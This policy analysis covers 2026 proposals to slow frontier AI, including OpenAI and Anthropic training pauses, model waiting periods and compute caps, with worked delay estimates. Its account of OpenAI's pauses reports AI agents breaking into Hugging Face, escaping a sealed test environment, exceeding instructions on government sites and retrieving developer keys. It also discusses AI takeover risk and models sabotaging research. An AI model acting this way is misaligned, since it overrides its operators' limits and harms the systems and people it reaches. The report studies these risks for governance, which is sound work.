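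Speeding up again may be the hardest part of a slowdown. AI Futures Project says the United States could return to full speed if Chinese dominance became imminent. But a large training run takes months, and by then companies may have promised their chips to customers. Officials would also have to agree that the danger was real and lift the restrictions. If restarting takes three months after a complete halt, China gains another 1.5 units, a quarter of the original lead.

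China's speed might not stay constant either. Suppose the United States has halted with three units of its lead left, and China then fully automates its coding, which doubles its speed from 0.5 to 1 unit a month. The United States now has three months left instead of six, and it might not learn of the speedup until some of that time has passed.

A cautious government would keep part of its lead in reserve. In the example, holding back three of the six units cuts the longest possible halt from twelve months to six, which would still be useful near a takeoff. Starting the slowdown early has a similar drawback, because it uses up lead that might be worth more later. The AI Futures Project thinks this drawback is less clear if American security is poor but improving, since China would then have less to steal during the slow period.

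China may not try to exploit a slowdown. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. AI Futures Project thinks China might even follow with restrictions of its own, because China also wants AI development to be safe. But goals can change once a government sees a chance to take the lead, so an American plan should not depend on Chinese restraint.

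### Why low risk takes longer than the lead lasts

AI Futures Project supports the United States slowing down on its own, but expects a large risk to remain even if the country uses its lead well. In the group's illustrative example, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans. Careful regulation that keeps the United States ahead of China lowers this to about 40%.

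To keep risk low, AI Futures Project wants far more time than the US lead provides. In Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's Thomas Larsen said that development should happen "over the course of many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of in a single year. The group therefore recommends an agreement between the major powers in which the United States and China slow down together and check on each other. It estimates that international agreements could add years and potentially decades.

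The group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an agreement. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that China might accept it because China is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. The two governments would find nearly all existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. The scenario assumes that China cheats as much as it can and hides about 1.5% of its computing power. The group calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A project with all of China's chips would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

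The inspection technology doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to get ready. A one-sided slowdown could cover much of that time, and AI Futures Project suggests that the experience would help in running an international system later.

Under an agreement, the United States would still lose its lead, but more slowly and in exchange for more time. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger doesn't determine who stays ahead, who sets the limits or who inspects military sites. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the things American politicians would least like to give away.

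According to the Japanese website Timewell, the scenario gives Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance. It rates Plan D, a race at full speed, as the most likely course, at 25 to 50%. It also outlines Plan C, in which the United States spends some of its lead on safety.

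## The training pauses and waiting periods of autumn 2026

No government has yet ordered a slowdown of this kind, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the second half of 2026. OpenAI did so twice, after its AI agents had misbehaved. Anthropic paused once, with no incident prompting it, and also promised to wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The promise probably matters more for lead time than the pauses do, because the company has to wait again with every new model.

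### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates that pause to July. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026), published the same day, described a pause in only part of the training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later, so the pause did not stop it from selling the model it already had.

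Despite the security upgrades OpenAI made that summer, its agents again escaped a sealed test environment on the weekend of 19 September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). On Friday 25 September the company disclosed that it was also reviewing several incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models.

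Condon reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. A condition like this makes more sense than a fixed date if the aim is safety. But OpenAI decides when it is confident enough, and outsiders can't tell in advance whether the pause will last a week or three months.

It is hard to estimate how much the pauses slowed OpenAI. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guessed that safety problems had slowed the company by roughly six weeks that autumn. The delay also depends on how much research continued during the pauses, since a company that stops a training run can still try out ideas for the next one.

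The pauses probably added little lead time. They came before any company was known to have fully automated its coding, so they would mostly have postponed the milestones without lengthening the time between them. They also didn't lead the American government to slow anyone else down. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

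### Amodei's two essays

Between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His other reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

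Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take long enough to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He did not mean halting training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that with current models, even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. The steps he has since announced would gain much less time than that.

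His plan had three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to on its own, was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so that they could check whether the company kept its promises. The second was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He thought they would need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

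In November, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's central estimate is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for AI research, though that threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

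METR's report led the forecasters to predict earlier dates. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had previously given even odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By 10 November all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed down. A rule that starts in 2027 may therefore apply to only a few generations of models before that happens.

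*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

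The company also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

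Amodei still rejected a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### How the delay adds up

A waiting period works because companies use older models to help build new ones. If a company has to wait before using its newest model in research, it continues with the previous model, but more slowly. The company loses some time in every generation, though less than the length of the wait.

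Suppose each model lets a company do research twice as fast as the model before it. Using model A, the company needs eight months to build model B. Using B, it needs four months to build C. D then takes two months and E takes one, so the company gets from A to E in 15 months.

Now add a wait of two months, or about 60 days, after each model. When the company finishes B, it has to carry on with A for two months, and in that time it does only as much work as B would have done in one. It has lost a month. The same thing happens in every generation:

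| Model | Time to build it without a wait | Time to build it with a 60-day wait | Date finished without a wait | Date finished with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 months | 9 months | Month 8 | Month 9 |
| C | 4 months | 5 months | Month 12 | Month 14 |
| D | 2 months | 3 months | Month 14 | Month 17 |
| E | 1 month | 2 months | Month 15 | Month 19 |

Four waits of two months delay model E by four months, not eight. As long as each wait ends before the next model is ready, the loss follows a simple rule:

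delay per generation = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

How much a waiting period delays research depends on how much each model improves on the last. If each model made research only 10% faster, a 60-day wait would set research back about five and a half days per generation, since the older model would be almost as good. If each made it four times as fast, the wait would set research back 45 days.

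The wait also has a larger proportional effect when generations are short. In the table, it makes the first generation one eighth longer and the last one twice as long. So most of the time gained relative to normal speed comes late in the process, when AI is most capable and, according to AI Futures Project, extra time is most valuable.

A fixed wait also rules out the most extreme kind of takeoff. If the invented company kept halving the time each generation takes, it would complete infinitely many generations by month 16. A two-month wait would prevent this, because each round of AI improving AI would take at least two months.

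### The nine-month version

In August, AI Futures Project had proposed a much longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the invented example, this rule would delay model E by 14 months, to month 29, nearly doubling the time from A to E. A 90-day wait would delay it by five and a half months, and a 14-day wait by four weeks.

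These delays are not exactly proportional to the wait. With a nine-month wait, the company often finishes another model before it is allowed to use the last one. It is therefore held back by more than one generation at a time, but it also spends less time on each generation than the wait lasts. In this example, a wait would have to last more than seven months to add a full year of delay.

AI Futures Project gave two other reasons for liking the idea. An AI that wanted to sabotage research, or pass its own goals to its successor, would have to wait longer for the chance. And if companies kept selling their models in the meantime, the public could use a new model before that model started working on its successor.

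The group also thought that people who doubt an intelligence explosion could accept the rule, because by their own reasoning it would cause little delay. In the 10% case above, where four generations each speed research up by only a tenth, a 60-day wait delays the last of them by about three weeks, so a sceptical legislator could support the rule as a precaution.

However, a waiting period would do very little at first. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds caps on research compute similarly good or slightly better than waiting periods, because caps slow research immediately. Using both would be best, if it were politically possible.

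### Modelled delays of days, weeks and months

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, used AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposed law would achieve. He assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which he called a generous assumption. His estimates are medians, and the possible results vary widely.

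| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Extra time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | About 1.5 to 3 months |
| Wait of 14 days, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | The same estimate | Close to none |

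The last column is the difference between the two delays. It is approximate, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. It still shows that a waiting period makes AI reach the first milestone later and gives people more time between that milestone and the next.

A government that treated full automation of coding as its warning would gain somewhat more time. AI would reach that milestone before it fully automated research, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably delay the milestone by less than two months, and perhaps hardly at all. The lead time from full automation of coding to AI that beats the top experts would grow by 1.5 to 5 months, which is between a tenth and a third of Lifland's earlier estimate of 1.25 years for that interval.

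Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days, so each day of waiting delays superintelligence by more than two days. They say the effect is modest because, as in the example above, researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

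The two sets of estimates support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on models from AI Futures Project. If that group is wrong about how much each new AI model speeds up research, both sets will be wrong in the same direction. If new AI models speed it up less than the group thinks, waiting adds less time, though the takeoff would then probably be slower anyway.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to the pretraining run has an effect of only two or three days, although he thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving existing models and testing new methods, and the delayed run can use what they learn. The delay also happens once, before the milestones, so it moves them all back together.

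Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose customers if it releases its next model six weeks late, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as before. The delay may also be worth more than two or three days if Anthropic does secure its weights in that time.

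### Which models would have to wait

Lifland's assumption that every small improvement has to wait is stricter than Amodei's proposal, which covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under Amodei's proposal, a developer could avoid waiting by improving its models in small steps. If the wait applied only to models at least 20% better than the previous one, a company could make five models in a row, each 15% better than the one before, without ever having to wait. The fifth would be about twice as good as the model the company started with.

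annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a good answer to this. Under that proposal, the developer compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The second 15% step would then bring the total improvement to 32%, and the company would have to wait.

The same post explains how an auditor could track the waiting time. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. The developer would send the auditor a hash of a checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90 as models developed problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency,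 for example if a company needed a corrected model to stop one already doing harm.

The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this too, but thought that developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Ideas for better training methods would also pile up unused, creating an overhang that might cause a sudden jump afterwards. The drawback of allowing training is that the company loses less time, since a long stretch of reinforcement learning, for instance, could continue throughout the wait.

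The auditors would also have to decide what counts as using a model for AI research. An engineer who asks the new model to fix a program might be working on a product, a safety test or the next training run, and the program might serve all three. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw this line with some practice. It would prefer to exempt safety research, unless companies found it too easy to present other work as safety research.

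A waiting period has the advantage of giving developers little reason to rush before it begins, even if the law exempts models finished earlier. In the invented example, a company that gets one model exempted from a 60-day wait saves one month, and it still has to wait with its next model.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes amending the waiting period so that no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that a company which doesn't trust its safeguards enough to release a model should trust them even less when the model is building a more powerful one. He also expects companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, because a release might provoke the public or the government and takes a lot of work that doesn't help with research.

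Patel's version would give outsiders more warning than a private wait. If an AI company had a model that could automate most of its research, other people would have 90 days to discover this before the company put the model to full use. In the two-month example, the company could finish its wait without anyone outside knowing that the model existed. The company's safety work before release would add to the 90 days.

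Releasing a model publicly is also risky, because rivals could train their own models on its answers and criminals might get past its safeguards. Patel suggests released models could refuse to help with frontier AI research, which would at least make them less useful to foreign competitors. Some people think the best models are already too dangerous to release. Under Patel's rule, a company with such a model couldn't use it for research either, and he regards that as an argument for the rule.

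### Whether two weeks is worth anything

Häggström (2026) criticized the 14-day wait two days after Amodei announced it, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that after six more generations Anthropic could no longer stop AI, so six 14-day waits would add 84 days. He meant this as an optimistic figure, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that no overhang builds up. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half as large.

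Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Slowing from 90 to 85 would lengthen a hypothetical twelve-month lead time by about three weeks, which is within the range of two to four weeks that Lifland's estimates imply.

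His deeper objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He argues that a company that thinks it might be on the way to destroying the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever anyone else does. Whether he is right depends on whether a more careless company would get there first. In RogerDearnaley's example of how Anthropic might see it, the company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads and 60% if someone else does, so stopping alone is a bad bet. Someone who thinks the two chances are nearly equal would reach the opposite conclusion.

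Lifland agrees with Häggström that the wait is too short, but calls its effect "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice. He disagrees more strongly with Amodei's apparent belief that the United States can make the risk very small without an international agreement. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If he is right, even the 90-day version is only a small part of what is needed.

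Practice is a stronger argument for a short pause than the days themselves. AI Futures Project wrote in August that early pacing sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to do it better later. In two weeks, Anthropic can find out whether its staff obey the rule, how often they disagree about what counts as research, and whether outside evaluators can check. Discovering these problems during a takeoff would be much worse. But a precedent could hold lawmakers back if they came to see 14 days as normal and 90 as extreme.

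Other critics suspected that Anthropic was giving up very little. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would then have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose the company if it had announced a false pause.

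That reply is only partly convincing. Employees would surely notice if pretraining secretly continued, but they might see nothing to expose if the company really did delay the run but chose a convenient time to do it. The outside evaluators at Anthropic could help by reporting when the company had planned to start the run and what it used its chips for instead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it had gone public (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the six-week delay to cost the company much. It doesn't prove that the delay was marketing, since shares move for many reasons and investors may have approved of better security. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the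 right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

### Whether rivals followed

In the days after Amodei's second essay, no rival appears to have adopted a waiting period or visibly used Anthropic's delay to get ahead. OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits on the same day as the essay, but did not promise to wait. Five days is far too short to tell whether rivals will do either, since a competitor that decided on 1 December to use the delay would have few visible results before the new year.

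Amodei expects other companies to copy good practices through a "race to the top". He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the same practices. In one encouraging case, Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators in September, and the White House accord later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The accord also followed several other events, so it can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

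Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. How long the 14-day wait delays a takeoff depends on both effects. If other companies copy it, the takeoff could come a few weeks later. If none do, the wait delays the takeoff only until the next company reaches the same point, which may be only days later.

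A legal requirement would solve this problem among American companies, but not between the United States and China. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay American developers' arrival at superintelligence by about four months. That is between half and all of the American lead estimated by AI Futures Project, though Chinese companies would probably slow down somewhat as well. Amodei, who says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, thinks the United States can accept the wait if it also keeps its chip export controls.

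## Capping the computing power used for AI research

A waiting period limits which models a company may use for research, but not how much computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposed that AI companies use only a small share of their computing power for research that makes models more capable. Companies would publish how they divide their computing power, and outside auditors would check the figures. In a repost on AI Futures Project's blog, Dean and Larsen roughly estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They thought a year was "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

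They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail. Still, their estimate of a year fits well with simpler models, which also show why a percentage cap is unlikely to add much more time than that.

### What companies would disclose

Under the proposal, each company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how many chip-hours it took. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals with an estimate of its own errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research.

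Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company, before and after a cap of about 20%:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The "before" column is plausible for a real company. The economist Li Gan examined one leading developer's accounts for 2026 and reported that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026).

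Unlike a pause, the cap offers a commercial benefit, because the hypothetical company would have more than two and a half times as much computing power to sell. Its models would improve more slowly, but so would those of every other company under the cap.

Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This keeps companies from relabelling their research, but it puts a lot of useful safety work under the cap. They admit it is hard to define capabilities research precisely.

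In August AI Futures Project had suggested avoiding most of this sorting by setting minimum shares of computing power instead of a cap, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish nearly all code and results from the safety work, so a company that used the safety share for capabilities research would be spending its own computing power to help its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group therefore wanted to start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

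### How much a cut slows progress

Two equations are enough to work out roughly what a cut does. The first describes how training adds to capability:

dE/dt = T × S

E is capability, T is the computing power that goes into training, and S is software efficiency, or how much capability the company gets from each unit of computing. The second describes how software improves:

growth rate of S = h(E) × X^a ÷ S^b

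X is the computing power spent on experiments. The elasticity a measures how strongly research effort responds to X, and b measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. h(E) is the help researchers get from AI, which depends on how capable the AI is.

Suppose a company cuts both T and X by a factor of k and holds them there. Its progress at first slows by the full factor of k, because each software improvement is now applied to much less training. Progress then partly recovers, until capability and software grow at the same rate, g. The first equation then gives E = T × S ÷ g.

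Let N be the number of times slower the company now moves than a company at the same level of capability that made no cut. It has T/k to train with and grows at g/N, so to have the same capability it must have software that is k/N times as good. Its software improves more slowly for two reasons. Fewer experiments slow it by a factor of k^a, and the better software is harder to improve, which slows it by a further (k/N)^b. Therefore:

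N = k^a × (k/N)^b, which gives N = k^((a + b)/(1 + b))

For a tenfold cut, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, N is 10^(1.4/1.8), or about 6. Running a tenth as many experiments makes research about 4 times slower. The company also needs software 1.7 times as good to reach the same capability, which makes further improvement about 1.5 times harder. Multiplying the two effects, 4 × 1.5, gives 6.

The formula gives sensible results at both extremes. If software never gets harder to improve (b = 0), only the loss of experiments matters, and progress slows by a factor of k^a, or about 4. If software is extremely hard to improve, progress depends only on chips, and the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10.

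In simulations with AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a tenfold cut in research computing power gave a median slowdown of a factor of 6, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. For a cut two years before AI fully automates coding, the median was about 5. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The elasticity is also uncertain because it comes from a poll of AI researchers. The true slowdown may be somewhat larger, because the equations treat training as one continuous run. Companies sometimes have to restart a model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

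Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an elasticity of 0.45, which would lower the slowdown from 6 to about 5. He also reinterprets METR's finding that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and once he accounts for those extra chips, AI's share falls below half. He concludes that the evidence favours limits on research compute.

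The table shows the slowdown for three sizes of cut. Going from 66% to 15% is a cut by a factor of 4.4. The last column uses a simpler rule from Gan's models, in which the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power it uses.

| Cut in research compute | a = 0.6, b = 0.8 | a = 0.45, b = 0.8 | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times slower | 1.6 times slower | 1.4 times slower |
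| 4.4 times | 3.2 times slower | 2.8 times slower | 2.1 times slower |
| 10 times | 6 times slower | 4.9 times slower | 3.2 times slower |

The formula gives a sixfold slowdown, which would turn a twelve-month lead time into six years, by comparing two companies that add no research chips, one with all its present chips and the other with a tenth as many. A percentage cap would have a much smaller effect because it would let the number of research chips keep growing.

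### If progress depends on chips alone

The equations above allow a software-only explosion. If one isn't possible, progress follows the growth of computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power behind the models also grew at a steady rate.

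In their model, experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore halve the horizon's growth rate, and the horizon would double every 14 months. If staff numbers also matter and keep growing as before, the same slowdown would cut the horizon's growth rate by about 45%, and the horizon would double about every 13 months.

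Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in computing power. The time horizon rose with computing power roughly as they expected, though it levelled off a little among the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. They also applied their model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which implied slower growth in computing power from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up in 2026 makes those dates look late, but the estimate of how much slower growth would delay progress may still be about right.

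The two models disagree most about a complete freeze on research chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would keep slowing, and an explosion could never start. In the model with the slowdown formula, AI would keep improving its own software, and an explosion could still come, but much later.

Which model is more accurate depends largely on whether research labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that it can fairly easily, at least in its baseline calculation. This would weaken a cap that covered only experiments. But automated researchers also run on chips, and Dean and Larsen's cap counts those chips, so a company could not simply replace its lost experiments with a million AI researchers.

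### Why 15% buys about a year

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a leading developer's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, it grows 4.4-fold in about 13 months. If a cap cut the share used for research from 66% to 15%, also a factor of 4.4, the company would take about 13 months to regain the research computing power it had just before the cap. From then on, it would have as much as an uncapped company had about 13 months earlier.

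The cap delays any milestone by less than 13 months, though, because the company also gets some research done during those first months. The delay is shorter if the milestone is close. This holds whether or not a software-only explosion is possible, because in both cases the company repeats an earlier schedule with a head start. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is just below this limit.

A tighter cap adds little extra time. Each halving of the permitted share adds at most six months, since that is how long the company takes to double its chips. AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave 5% for capabilities research. The group assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5%. That makes the effective share 10% and the longest possible delay about 16 months. Slower growth in computing power would lengthen the delay more. If computing power doubled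 only once a year, perhaps because investors lost patience, the 15% cap could delay a milestone by up to 26 months.

Capping the number of chips used for AI research would slow a takeoff far more than capping their share. Suppose a takeoff at full speed takes 18 months, and research speed follows Gan's square-root rule. A 15% cap that begins when the Automated Coder arrives would stretch the takeoff to about 27 months. If the regulator instead fixed the cap at the number of chips that made up 15% on the first day, the takeoff would last about five and a half years. An earlier freeze also had a large effect in one run of AI Futures Project's model. When computing power for research stopped growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039 instead of 2030.

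The Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* recommends combining a hard cap on a company's total research compute with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. It also recommends a limit on any single training run as a backstop.

The United States could hardly maintain a fixed limit alone, because China would catch up long before the five and a half years were over. A 15% cap suits a one-sided slowdown better, because the delay it causes is no longer than the time China is estimated to need to catch up, about a year.

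### When to start

Starting the cap early delays the acceleration more but may hardly lengthen the lead time, because it also delays the milestone. The table below extends the assumptions from the 18-month example to the years before the Automated Coder. All figures are in months.

| When a 15% cap begins | Delay to the Automated Coder | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Added lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
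| Two years before the Automated Coder | 10.4 | 12.0 | 1.6 |
| One year before | 7.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| At the Automated Coder | 0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Six months after | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Twelve months after | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

A government that mainly wants more time before AI beats the top experts should therefore start the cap early. One that treats the Automated Coder as its warning, and needs as much time as possible to respond, would get the longest lead time by starting the cap on the day of the warning. Waiting for the warning is riskier, because a government that took six months to agree that AI had reached the milestone would lose about 1.7 months of the possible gain, and it might change its mind and never act.

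If the forecasters are right that AI will fully automate its own research in 2027, a cap that starts in January 2027 would probably come less than a year before the Automated Coder. On these assumptions, the cap would add about four to nine months of lead time.

In August, AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, but its members disagreed about starting immediately. Some thought this was clearly good, and others thought it was neutral or only slightly good. By November, the case for waiting had weakened because they expected the milestone sooner. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wrote that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible and that disclosures should come first. Disclosures could help a company show its rivals that it was going slower, and a later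 law could build on a system that already worked.

### Time gained early

A constant percentage cap also adds most of its extra time early, when it is less useful. In the 18-month example, the cap adds 4.8 months to the first six months' worth of AI progress, 2.7 months to the next six months' worth, and only 1.7 months to the last. The company keeps adding chips, so the cap weakens just as the company's AI becomes more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

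The regulator could respond by lowering the percentage as AI improves. To hold the number of research chips steady, it would have to halve the cap every six months, from 15% to 7.5% and then to 3.75%. Companies would fight each reduction, so a law that set the schedule in advance would be more likely to survive than one that required a new decision at each step. The regulator could also add a waiting period, whose effect grows as models improve faster. elifland and romeo think the two policies are close enough in value that people should push for one if it proves much easier to pass.

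As with any one-sided slowdown, early time is worth more if American security is poor but improving.

### Work brought forward

Any announced start date gives companies a reason to do research before it. But the incentive is fairly weak for this cap, under the earlier rule for when companies benefit from hurrying. The cap would still apply to a company's later work, however much it had finished early.

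The companies already use a high share of their chips for research, which makes a cap effective and also leaves few spare chips for a rush before it starts. If the invented company stopped serving customers and put all its working chips into capabilities research, the share used for that research would rise from 66% to 93%. By the square-root rule, its research would go about 19% faster. With six weeks' notice, it would bring forward about a week of work. With a year's notice, it would bring forward a little over two months of work but lose a year's revenue.

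Companies could still change what they work on in the months before the cap. AI Futures Project worries that before a full pause, companies would generate large amounts of training data to use later. They might also start their largest training runs early and leave research that needs less computing power for afterwards. Short notice limits this, and Dean and Larsen's proposal came out only about six weeks before its suggested start. However, that would also leave companies very little time to build the logging system.

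While it lasts, a percentage cap also gives companies an incentive to buy more chips, because the number they can use for research rises with the total. This is expensive, since they would have to find paying customers or safety projects for the other 85%, but the most successful companies might do it. A limit on the number of research chips would remove the incentive.

### What happens when a cap ends

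Suppose a 15% cap begins at the Automated Coder and ends after twelve months. In the same example, the company is then 5.3 months behind where it would have been without the cap. It can now return to using 66% of its chips for research, and it has more chips than an uncapped company would have had at the same level of capability. It therefore advances faster from that level than the uncapped company would have, makes up nearly half the delay, and completes the takeoff 2.9 months late.

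This is an overhang, and the extra speed comes at the most dangerous stage. A regulator could avoid it by raising the permitted share slowly. Gan shows that if computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts its takeoff a year late can follow the full-speed schedule exactly with an eighth of its chips, instead of the half it would originally have needed. It would never need the old share again to match the old speed, and it could use the remaining chips for safety research or customers.

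Software improvements can also accumulate. If a government delays only large training runs, researchers keep discovering better methods, which they can use all at once when the government allows a run. Lifland warns that this could cause a sudden burst of progress. China could also steal the unused methods before the American company had benefited from them. Dean and Larsen's cap covers experiments as well as training, so it also slows the discoveries and leaves fewer unused methods.

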